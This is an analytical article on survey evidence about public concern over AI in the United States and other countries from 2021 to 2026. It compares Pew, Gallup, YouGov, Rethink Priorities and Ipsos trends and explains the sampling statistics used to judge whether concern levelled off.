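# Why public concern about AI levelled off after 2023 while AI kept improving

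## What do pollsters mean by concern about AI, and how do they track it?

The best-known measure of public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington that has asked American adults nearly the same question six times since 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in November 2021, and 38% in December 2022. The share rose to 52% by early August 2023 and stayed within two points of that through 2025.

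Over those years, companies released models that reason through a problem before answering, programs that turn a sentence into realistic video, and assistants that hold a spoken conversation. If people worried about AI in proportion to what it can do, concern should have kept rising. It is hard to say why it didn't without knowing what the 52% measures, because headlines use "concern" for several different things.

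### Asking the same question again

A tracking question is a survey question that a pollster repeats in the same words over time, so that a change in the answers reflects a change in opinion. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that repeated surveys, begun when an innovation is new, record how the public's response changes as it develops. Pew has tracked internet use, for example, from about 40% of adults in the 1990s to nearly all adults now.

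To track concern over time, pollsters have to keep the wording of their questions fixed. Roser (2026) warns that a slightly different phrasing or list of answers can shift results substantially, in a comparison of five AI surveys titled *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, but still counted the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

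Pew asks people how they feel about AI's growing role in daily life. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, that excitement outweighs their concern, or that they feel both equally. Some respondents see the "excited" answer first and others see the "concerned" answer first, so the order doesn't favor either one. The "equally" answer always comes last.

The 2021 question had a different introduction. Pew first explained that AI programs learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" where it now says "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports all six readings as one trend, which seems reasonable. The result barely moved when the wording changed, from 37% to 38%. A wording effect and a real shift may have cancelled each other out in 2022, but the jump came afterwards, between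 two surveys with identical wording. The difference in wording may also be smaller than it looks, because in the 2025 questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2025), people read almost the same definition of AI just before the concern question, as the lead-in to a question about how much they had heard about AI.

One other change falls inside the flat period. Pew ran these surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since added some telephone interviews.

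### How large a change has to be

Every poll questions a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. The margin of error puts a size on that. At the usual 95% confidence level, if a pollster repeated a survey many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the results would land within the margin of the true figure for the whole population. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the margin is

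1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents. With *p* at one half, the formula gives a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Pew's published margin is 1.8 because weighting a sample to match the population reduces precision somewhat. The effect was larger in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, which had a published margin of 3.3 points, compared with 2.6 from the simple formula.

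The margin of error on the change between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 with a margin of 1.6 points, and the 2026 poll had a margin of 1.8 points. The margin on the change between them is about 2.4 points, so the rise from 50% to 52% over that year is too small to distinguish from chance.

When YouGov, an online polling company, surveys about 1,100 people, the margin of error is roughly four points. Two such polls have to differ by nearly six points for the difference to be statistically significant, so a real rise of four points could easily go undetected. Steady results from small samples are therefore weaker evidence that concern is stable than steady results from Pew's larger ones.

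The margin of error covers only chance differences in who gets sampled, not errors from question wording or a systematically skewed sample.

### Who answers

Pew surveys a probability-based panel, a standing group of people recruited by drawing residential addresses at random from across the country. This gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. Pew then weights the answers by gender, race, education, party and other traits. For years it also supplied tablets and data plans to members without internet at home.

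YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which people join by choice. To make its sample resemble the country, YouGov draws a random set of people from a large Census Bureau survey, picks panel members who match them on traits such as age, race, education and region, and weights the result. This corrects for differences in those traits, but not for other differences between people who sign up to take surveys and those who don't, or for respondents who click through carelessly. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew found 3% when it put the same question to its own panel.

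But an opt-in panel is more useful for tracking than that example implies. If every poll over-represents the same kind of person, the level will be wrong, but the change from one poll to the next may still be about right. The difference between a YouGov figure from one year and a Pew figure from another shouldn't be treated as a trend.

### The jump of 2022 to 2023

Pew ran its December 2022 survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this kind of AI to a mass audience. It ran the next in the week from 31 July 2023. Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, told TechNewsWorld that the 14-point change in eight months was "a notable shift in public opinion". If anything, that is cautious, because chance would account for less than three of the 14 points if each survey had a margin of error of two points.

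| Feeling about AI in daily life (% of US adults) | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 |
| More excited than concerned | 18 | 15 | 10 |

Most of the change came from the balanced answer, which lost ten points, while the excited answer lost five. The typical shift was therefore from mixed feelings to mostly negative ones, and switching directly from enthusiasm to worry may not have been common.

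Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* shows that concern rose both among people who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard a little. The concerned share rose from 31% to 47% in the first group and by 19 points to 58% in the second. The share of people who had heard "a lot" also grew, from 26% to 33%. Because that group was the less concerned of the two at both dates, its growth alone would, if anything, have lowered the average level of concern.

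### Four things that headlines run together

*General concern* is what people report when a pollster asks whether AI worries them. Pew measures it by asking how people feel about AI, without mentioning any particular danger.

*Expected harm* is a forecast. Quinnipiac University (2026) asks people whether, in their day-to-day life, AI "will do more good than harm or do more harm than good". A person can expect AI to be useful on the whole and still be uneasy about it. Dreksler and colleagues stress that thoughts, feelings and behaviour are separate components of an attitude, and they found that the great majority of AI survey questions ask about thoughts.

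*Fear of extinction* is concern about one extreme outcome. YouGov measures it by asking how concerned people are, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It first asked this in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, in which 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics suspected that the preceding questions, one of which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had primed people. A few days later, YouGov ran a second poll that removed or moved those questions and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. The results were nearly the same, at 18% and 28%.

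That second poll also shows that being concerned about an outcome is different from thinking it likely. 62% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the figures happened to be close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned, but the concern figure still doesn't measure how many people expect AI to end humanity.

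*Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, or where it ranks among their priorities, rather than how much it worries them when someone brings it up. The classic measure is an open question that Gallup (2026) asks Americans by telephone: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents get no list, so AI comes up only if they think of it themselves. In every month from March to September 2026, 1% or less gave answers that fell under "the advancement of computers and technology", the category closest to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table. In September, 30% named the government and poor leadership.

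People can fear AI without considering it a top political issue. Lakshya Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*. In it, 27% said that human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. People treat many remote dangers this way, so a low rank among national problems is weak evidence of whether people are worried.

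### A balance of feelings

Pew's three answers show whether concern or excitement is stronger, but not how strong either one is. Someone who was mildly uneasy about AI and not at all excited in 2023, and badly frightened by 2025, would have answered "more concerned than excited" both times. Someone whose worry and excitement both doubled could have given the middle answer both times, and someone who lost interest in AI's benefits could have moved into the concerned group without worrying any more than before.

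Asking about concern and excitement separately produces very different results. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults must have been both. The 80% does not contradict Pew's 52%, because many people who are somewhat concerned are also somewhat excited, and many of them choose the middle answer in Pew's format. Quinnipiac's format also separates the 38% who were very concerned from the 42% who were somewhat concerned, which Pew's question does not.

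Some people probably also use the middle answer, "equally" concerned and excited, to say they are not sure. Pew offers "not sure" as an option on many of its AI questions, and Yam notes that around a fifth of people choose it on some of them, since most people don't think much about AI. The concern question has no such option, and only 1% or 2% leave it blank. Some of the people who answer "equally" may therefore not feel much concern or excitement.

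One measure of concern can therefore stay flat while another changes. People can feel more strongly while the balance of opinion stays the same, their forecasts can become more pessimistic or optimistic without much change in how they feel, and people who were already worried can come to treat the issue as a higher priority. In the year to May 2024, for example, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, while Pew's figure hardly changed.

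### What would count as a levelling-off

A tracking question has levelled off, or reached a plateau, when its readings show no change larger than its sampling error. Two similar readings are weak evidence of a plateau, because a rise of one point a year would be too small to detect between consecutive Pew surveys but would add up to a meaningful change by the fourth or fifth. The whole series of readings therefore has to show no trend.

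A rise or fall larger than the combined margin of error would count against a plateau, as would a series of small changes in the same direction or evidence that a change in wording or method had hidden a real shift. If fear of extinction grew while Pew's measure of general concern stayed flat, general concern would still have levelled off, but it would be wrong to say that Americans had stopped becoming more worried about AI. A steady average also doesn't prove that individuals kept their opinions, since shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

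The date a poll series begins also affects how its results can be interpreted. Pew has two readings from before the jump in concern, so its data show that concern levelled off at a new, higher level. YouGov first asked its extinction question in April 2023, shortly after more than a thousand technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It has no earlier reading for comparison, and the public may have been unusually anxious when it took the first one. A later fall on that question could mean that people had grown calmer about AI, or only that the news had turned to other subjects.

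## Did American concern level off between 2023 and 2025?

Concern levelled off on Pew's question. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in August 2023, 51% a year later and 50% in June 2025. But other pollsters who repeated their own questions over those two years found quite different trends. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell by nine points and stayed down. Concern on YouGov's question about extinction fell for 20 months, then recovered most of the loss by the summer of 2025. YouGov also found that the share who expect AI to be bad for society rose by 13 points in seven months.

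Grouped by shape, the readings are:

| Question and type of panel | Field dates | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: Pew, more concerned than excited (probability-based) | 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| | 12–18 Aug 2024 | 5,410 | 51% |
| | 9–15 Jun 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |
| Fall, then flat: Gallup, more harm than good (probability-based) | 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | 40% |
| | 29 Apr–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | 31% |
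| | 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | 31% |
| Dip and partial recovery: YouGov, very or somewhat concerned about extinction (opt-in) | 3 Apr 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| | 20 Nov 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| | 14–18 Mar 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| | 5–7 Mar 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| | 27–30 Jun 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| Dip, then rise: YouGov, negative effects on society (opt-in) | 14–18 Mar 2024 | 1,073 | 42% |
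| | 18–21 Mar 2024 | 1,145 | 44% |
| | 27 Nov–3 Dec 2024 | 1,110 | 34% |
| | 5–7 Mar 2025 | 1,132 | 40% |
| | 23–25 Apr 2025 | 1,100 | 41% |
| | 27–30 Jun 2025 | 1,112 | 47% |
| | 8–11 Aug 2025 | 1,122 | 45% |

### Is Pew's line really flat?

The 2024 figure comes from the survey behind Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, and the 2025 figure from Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. The other two answers also barely moved. In the trend accompanying Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the "equally" answer stays between 36% and 38% over these three surveys, and the excited answer at 10% or 11%.

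Still, 52, 51, 50 is also a steady drift downwards, and Pew's samples are large enough for a small drift to matter. A significance test shows how easily chance alone could produce a gap of two points. It compares the gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in it. For two separate samples of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, with results *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is

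√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂).

Concern was 52% among 11,201 people in 2023 and 50% among 5,023 people in 2025. The standard error of the difference is 0.85 percentage points. The two-point drop is 2.4 times that, above the 1.96 conventionally required for significance at the 95% level, so taken at face value, the results show that concern fell.

But the formula leaves out weighting, which reduces precision by counting some respondents more heavily than others. The design effect is the factor by which weighting multiplies the square of the standard error. In March 2025, YouGov's weights averaged one and had a standard deviation of 0.921. A common approximation puts the design effect at one plus the square of that standard deviation, or 1.85, so the 1,132 respondents gave about as much precision as 610 unweighted ones. The margin of error for 610 people is 4 points, which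 is what YouGov published.

Weighting adds less uncertainty to Pew's estimates. Pew's margin of error for June 2025 is 1.6 points, which accounts for weighting, while the simple formula, which ignores it, gives 1.38. Squaring their ratio gives a design effect of 1.34. If the 2023 survey had the same design effect, the standard error of the change would rise to 0.98 points, and the two-point gap would be 2.04 times that standard error.

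The ratio is only just above the 1.96 threshold, and a small change could bring it below. Pew publishes whole percentages, so the gap between the two samples could be anything from one point to three. A design effect of 1.7 in 2023 would also bring the ratio below 1.96. Concern may have fallen slightly, but the drop deserves little weight, particularly as Pew's next reading, in 2026, was back at 52%.

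The test is much more informative about whether concern rose. The 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 3.9 points to a fall of 0.1 points. Even if rounding hid a whole point, concern could plausibly have risen by at most about one point over those 22 months.

The earlier rise, from 38% mostly concerned in December 2022 to 52%, was much larger relative to its sampling error than the later changes. If Pew questioned 5,000 people in 2022 and the same design effect applied, the standard error of the change is 0.96 points, and the 14-point rise is more than 14 times as large. The assumed sample size hardly matters, because chance would be a reasonable explanation only if Pew had questioned about 60 people or fewer in 2022.

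Pew's main measure of concern stayed flat, but a related one rose. Kennedy and colleagues found that 61% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, up from 55% in 2024. The share who were comfortable with the control they had fell only from 19% to 17%, while the "not sure" share fell from 26% to 21%. Much of the increase therefore probably came from undecided people making up their minds. Pew's concern question has no "not sure" option, so it would not capture that shift in the same way.

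### Perceived harm fell in one step

Gallup and Bentley University run a yearly survey on business and society that asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In May 2023, they surveyed 5,458 adults, and 40% said AI does more harm than good.

The whole fall between 2023 and 2025 in the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI came in the first year. The share was 31% in both Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). Most of the difference went to the neutral answer, which rose from 50% in 2023 to 56% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Only 12% saw more good than harm in 2025. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall, because the margin of error on the change from 2023 to 2024 would be about two and a half points even with a design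 effect of two.

Timing may partly explain why perceived harm dropped by nine points in Gallup's polling in a year when Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. Gallup took its first reading 11 weeks before Pew did, and only weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a significant increase in how threatened US adults felt by AI between late 2021 and April and May 2023, based on surveys of about 1,200 people each time. If that alarm peaked in the spring and had partly faded by August, Gallup's drop would include a decline that happened before Pew's poll.

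The other possibility is that the two questions measure different things, and Gallup's 2024 results give this some support. Only 31% of adults in that survey thought AI did more harm than good, but at least two-thirds were concerned about each of six uses of AI that Gallup listed, including 85% for hiring decisions and 83% for driving vehicles. Many of the people who gave Gallup the neutral answer must therefore have been concerned about particular uses, and could still have told Pew that they were more concerned than excited.

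Answers to other questions in the same Gallup surveys followed different trends. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years barely changed, at 75% in 2023 and 2024 and 73% in 2025, even though views of AI's overall balance of harm and good improved. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, but most of that gain came in the second year, after perceived harm had stopped falling. The share with little or no trust in businesses was still 77% in 2024 and fell to 69% in 2025.

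### Fear of extinction dipped and mostly came back

YouGov has repeated its question about AI causing human extinction more often than Pew or Gallup have repeated theirs, but with smaller samples. The share of Americans who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 39% in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and 36% around the start of December 2024. It was 37% in March 2025, then rose to 43% in late June (YouGov, 2025).

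The ten-point fall in extinction fear between April 2023 and December 2024 is well established, because it is more than twice the two polls' combined margin of error of a little over four points. The recovery is less certain. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 barely exceeds its margin of error of about 5.7 points, although the seven-point rise from December to June is a little safer. Extinction fear was three points lower in June 2025 than in April 2023, but that gap is within the margin of error, so it's quite possible that fear had fully returned to its earlier level.

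YouGov's two polls from 2023 covered all US adults, whereas the later ones covered only adult citizens. The published questionnaire from March 2025 also puts the extinction question after a list of 15 other possible harms from AI, from deepfakes to mental health problems. Neither difference is likely to explain the fall, because the second poll that YouGov ran in April 2023 covered only citizens, used a different question order, and still found 46%.

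Strong concern seems to have recovered less fully than milder concern. The share who were very concerned fell from 19% in April 2023 to 14% in March 2025, then rose to 16% by June. The share who were somewhat concerned fell from 27% to 23%, then returned to 27%. These are small differences in small samples, but if they are real, most of the increase in 2025 was in milder concern.

The share of Americans who appear to fear AI depends heavily on the question, even when the trend does not. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change. Six weeks earlier, 43% had said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The share is much lower when people have to choose among dangers than when they are asked only about AI.

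### The rise in expected harm to society began from an unusually low reading

In March 2024, YouGov asked two separate samples of Americans what effects they expected AI to have on society, and 42% of the first and 44% of the second expected negative effects (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). The share was 34% when YouGov asked the same question in December 2024, then 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. YouGov wrote in June 2025 that the share had "steadily increased", but this describes only the polls since December 2024.

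Against that earlier level, most of the 13-point rise disappears. When YouGov asked again in August 2025, the negative share was 45%, so it had stopped climbing. The two polls from March 2024 average 43% and the two from the summer of 2025 average 46%, while the margin on the difference between two such averages is about four points. Without December 2024, the six remaining readings all lie between 40% and 47%, a spread that chance alone could produce. (A chi-squared test, which adds up how far each reading strays from the average relative to its sampling error, gives about 8.5, and it would take 11.1 to rule out chance.)

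Optimism about AI's effect on society didn't decline steadily either. It was 35% in December 2024 and 30% in March 2025. YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025) found 36% in late April, but the figure was 26% two months later and 32% in August. Opinion may have changed that much, but more likely some of the movement comes from differences between opt-in samples that the published margin of error doesn't cover.

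The December 2024 poll also found less concern on several other measures. Only 22% expected AI to have a negative effect on their own lives, compared with 27% in March 2024 and 28% in March 2025. Among people with jobs, 28% were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. YouGov's other readings on this question were almost identical, at 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. YouGov left out the December figure when it described the series as steady.

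All of these answers came from the same 1,110 people, so they aren't independent evidence of a dip. A sample that happened to be less worried than the public would have lowered every figure. Or Americans may have worried less about AI in the weeks after a presidential election because they had other things to think about. The December poll was also the first of these that YouGov weighted by how people had voted in 2024, but that probably made little difference. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be mostly concerned about AI, and YouGov's figures were high again in June 2025 with the same weighting.

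The doubt about the December poll matters much more for the rise in pessimism about society than for the fall in extinction concern. Without that poll, the rise in pessimism has no starting point, but extinction concern still falls from 46% to 39% by March 2024 and is at 37% a year later.

YouGov has also compared answers to different questions, which makes pessimism seem to have grown earlier. In March 2024, it reported that 42% expected AI's effects on society to be negative, and compared this with June 2023, when 35% in a poll about the overall effects of several technologies said AI was having a negative effect. In December 2024, YouGov asked the same respondents about both past and future effects, and 28% thought AI's effects on society had been negative so far, while 34% expected them to be negative. The difference in wording could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent seven-point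 rise. On the question about effects so far, pessimism seems to have fallen from 35% in June 2023 to 28% in December 2024.

Some signs suggest that opinion hardened in the spring of 2025. Between March and June, the share who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and concern about dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings also rose by five points each. Distrust of AI's accuracy rose from 43% to 50%. Each five-point change is within the margin of error, and all of them come from the same two samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

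### Everyday worry rose, then nearly stopped

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, runs Pulse, a survey of US adults that tracks attitudes to charitable giving and to a range of causes, including AI. The first wave had 4,890 respondents between July and September 2024, and the second had about 5,600 between February and April 2025. Rethink Priorities adjusts the results to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, party, and state and region.

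Pulse asks people how much they worry in their daily lives about the impact AI might have on them and on society more broadly, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". Rethink Priorities had already asked the question in April and June 2023, before Pulse existed. The April poll of 2,444 adults also covered a pause on AI research and the risk of extinction.

In early 2025, 19% of adults worried about AI "not at all" and 37% "only a little bit". So a majority hardly worried about it from day to day, while half the country told Pew they were more concerned than excited. The two results are compatible because Pew's question doesn't measure how often people think about AI.

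To compare surveys, Rethink Priorities uses a statistic called the probability of superiority. Imagine picking one person at random from the later survey and one from the earlier survey. The statistic is the probability that the later person is the more worried of the two, with half of all ties added:

P(later > earlier) + ½ P(later = earlier).

The measure is .50 if nothing has changed and 1 if everyone in the later survey is more worried than everyone in the earlier one. It suits a question like this because it uses only the order of the answers, so nobody has to decide whether "a lot" is twice as much worry as "a fair amount".

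Rethink Priorities found "modest but reliable" increases in worry about AI between 2023 and early 2025. It reported them as a probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen respondent from the later survey is more worried than one from the earlier survey, with ties counted as half. This was .59 from April 2023 to early 2025 and .57 from June 2023 to early 2025. If answers followed a bell curve, these figures would correspond to a rise of between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation. Rethink Priorities also says they mean that 57% to 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. That goes a bit too far, because the statistic compares random pairs of people and includes half of the ties.

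Between the two waves of Pulse, a randomly chosen respondent from 2025 had only a .51 chance of being more worried than one from the earlier wave, counting ties as half, with an uncertainty range from .50 to .52. Judging by the published shares, the 2025 respondent would be more worried in roughly 37% of pairs and less worried in 35%. The remaining 28% would be ties, which are common with only five answers to choose from. Most of the small change came from a fall in "only a little bit" answers, from 41% to 37%, while "a fair amount" rose from 27% to 29%.

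The same survey asked half its respondents, 2,818 people, to rate several statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. Agreement averaged 1.2 for the statement that AI poses significant danger and −0.3 for accelerating AI development to gain its benefits. Both were close to their 2024 levels, though support for acceleration was slightly higher. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls also barely changed, from 36% in December 2024 to 37% in March 2025.

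Rethink Priorities took the small change between the waves as a possible sign that worry was "tapering off", perhaps because AI use and powerful language models were becoming normal. It wrote that a third wave later in 2025 would allow a more convincing test, but there appear to be no published results on AI worry from that wave. The evidence for a plateau in everyday worry is therefore still two surveys about half a year apart, a short time for a measure that had moved only modestly in the preceding year and a half. The normalisation explanation is also still a guess, since Rethink Priorities didn't test it against any others.

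The increase before that is harder to fit with the other polls. Most of it came between June 2023 and the summer of 2024, when Pew's figure was flat for all but the first few weeks and YouGov's extinction figure was falling. It also counts against the idea that worry peaked in the spring of 2023, because the increase measured from April is slightly larger than the increase measured from June. One possible reason is that people who were already mostly concerned began to think about AI more often, as it turned up in their jobs and news feeds, without changing their answer to Pew. The other questions in the surveys also differed, but this probably doesn't explain the increase, because the April 2023 survey asked about AI risk, which if anything should have made people more worried.

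### Which claims of a plateau hold

General concern, as Pew measures it, did not rise meaningfully between August 2023 and June 2025. This is the most secure finding here because it comes from large random samples and fixed wording. The job measures, Gallup's national forecast and YouGov's question about people's own jobs, also ended the period within two points of where they began. The data on everyday worry support a plateau too, but only from mid-2024 onwards.

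Broader claims about whether Americans grew calmer or more worried about AI depend on the choice of question and dates. Gallup's harm question suggests they grew calmer, as does YouGov's extinction question if the comparison stops before June 2025. YouGov's question about society suggests they grew more worried if the comparison starts in December 2024, as do Rethink Priorities' readings from the spring of 2023. Fear of extinction should not count as a plateau, because it fell a long way before returning to near its starting point.

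Pew surveyed in August 2024 and June 2025, so it would have missed a similar fall and recovery in general concern over the winter between them. Any such dip was probably small, judging by YouGov's polls, which also let people choose words that describe their feelings about AI. The share who chose "concerned" was 49% in March 2024, 46% in December and 47% the following March.

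## Did concern level off in other countries?

Concern levelled off in much of the world, not only in the United States. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether AI products make them nervous. Average nervousness rose steeply between late 2021 and mid-2023, then changed little up to 2025. It was flat in English-speaking countries and Western Europe but kept rising in a few other countries, including Colombia and Japan.

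Other countries can help explain why concern levelled off, because the same AI models reached them at about the same time, while their politics, news and labour markets differ. The British government's science department, DSIT, found in 2025–26 that 97% of UK adults were at least aware of AI, and 56% had used the kind that answers queries in human-like text or speech. If concern stopped rising in many countries at once, the cause is more likely to be something they share than something specific to the United States.

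### The same question in about 30 countries

Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". It surveyed 19,504 people in 28 countries for the first round in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. On average, 39% agreed, according to its *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022). Its *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) reports that the average had risen to 52% by May and June 2023.

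The next report, Ipsos (2024), opened with the heading "A peak or plateau?" and gave an average of 50%. The average was 53% in spring 2025, when Ipsos (2025) described nervousness as "mostly flat year over year". Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that it was 50% again in the 2026 edition.

These averages count every country equally, so Ireland counts as much as India. The list of countries also changes from one edition to the next, which can change the average even if nobody's opinion changes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, gives the 2025 average as 52% instead of 53%, apparently because it includes Chinese results that Ipsos didn't publish.

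Comparing the same countries over time is safer. In the 29 countries that took part in all three years, average nervousness was 51.5% in 2023, 50.4% in 2024 and 52.6% in 2025, a net rise of about one point. Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* reports a 12-point rise over the 18 months before the 2023 survey across the 24 countries it could compare, with increases in every one.

The changes between 2023 and 2025 varied a lot by country, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. That gives the average change a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a net rise of one point could easily be chance. The two-point rise from 2024 to 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than twice its standard error. Nervousness may have been rising again by spring 2025, after a small dip. The 2026 average shows no sign that the rise continued, although the list of countries had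 changed again.

The average hides several different patterns:

| Nervous about AI products (%) | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries surveyed | 39 | 52 | 50 | 53 |
| United States | 52 | 63 | 64 | 64 |
| Britain | 50 | 65 | 64 | 61 |
| Germany | 37 | 46 | 44 | 46 |
| Japan | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| Colombia | 39 | 45 | 48 | 56 |

The American figures match Pew's, with a jump by 2023 and almost no movement afterwards, even though Ipsos uses a different question and a different kind of sample. Britain and Germany had the same pattern, though Germans were much less nervous throughout. In Japan, nervousness rose slowly from a very low level, without a jump or a plateau. In Colombia, most of the increase came after 2023, when nervousness had already stopped rising in the other Western countries in the table.

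The pattern looks similar across wider groups of countries. In five English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and the United States), nervousness averaged 64% in each year from 2023 to 2025. In seven Western European countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), it averaged 50%, 49% and 50%. All of the net rise came from the other 17 countries, where the average went from 48% to 50%.

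In Ipsos surveys, nervousness about AI rose in some countries and fell in others between 2023 and 2025. Ipsos interviewed about 770 people per country on average in 2025, and with samples of that size, two readings have to differ by about five points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Nervousness rose by more than that in Colombia (11 points), Hungary (9), India (7), and Chile, Mexico and Japan (6 each). It fell by six points in South Africa and Italy. Chance alone would produce only one or two changes that large among 29 countries, so some of these eight are probably real. But Ipsos may have interviewed fewer people in some of these countries, and with samples of 500, only the changes in Colombia, Hungary and India would be larger than chance could easily explain.

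Views of AI's benefits changed differently from nervousness. *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025), a chapter of the previous year's AI Index, compares Ipsos's first round with 2024. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 37% to 47% in Germany and from 31% to 41% in France, two of the countries that had been most sceptical. Nervousness also rose over the same period, by seven points in Germany and 17 in France. Many people must therefore have become more convinced that AI is useful without becoming calmer about it. Gallup's and Pew's American figures diverged in a similar way.

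### What the online samples do to the comparison

Ipsos interviews people online in almost every country it surveys, so it misses people without internet access. It warned that its 2023 samples in 14 countries, including Brazil, Chile, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa, were more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. Colombia's figure therefore describes better-connected Colombians, and comparing it with Germany's partly compares different sorts of people.

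The bias towards affluent graduates in these samples may exaggerate excitement more than it distorts nervousness. Averaged across all the countries in 2023, 54% of people with higher education were nervous about AI products, against 51% of those with the least education, while 59% and 47% were excited. Upper-income respondents were also more excited than lower-income ones (61% to 50%) but about equally nervous (51% to 53%). All these figures exclude people who never go online, so they can't show how much leaving those people out distorts the results.

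As with YouGov's opt-in panel, the trends are more reliable than the levels if the bias stays about the same, but the bias may change if internet access is spreading or Ipsos is recruiting different people. India's figure fell from 58% to 51% and then rose to 65% in a single year, and Ipsos's 2023 interviews there were not all online. A change in who answered seems at least as likely to explain the 14-point rise as a change in opinion.

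Ipsos lists the samples from four of the six countries with the largest rises (Chile, Colombia, India and Mexico) as skewed, but not those from Hungary and Japan. The evidence that nervousness kept rising outside the West is therefore weaker than the evidence that it stopped rising in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries.

Levels of concern may also differ because people in some countries are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. In India, 65% agreed in 2025 that AI products made them nervous, and 65% agreed that the same products made them excited. In Japan, the figures were 29% and 46%. Japanese people may have weaker feelings about AI, but they may also be less inclined to agree with statements about it.

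### Britain: steady nerves, less excitement

Britain is the only country besides the United States where several other surveys add to the evidence. On Ipsos's question, 65% of Britons were nervous in 2023, 64% in 2024, 61% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. That looks like a plateau at about the American level.

British excitement about AI fell from 42% in 2023 to 38%, then 37%, and then 29% in 2026. The last drop is too large to be chance. On a question like Pew's, which asks people to weigh concern against excitement, the drop would probably have looked like growing concern.

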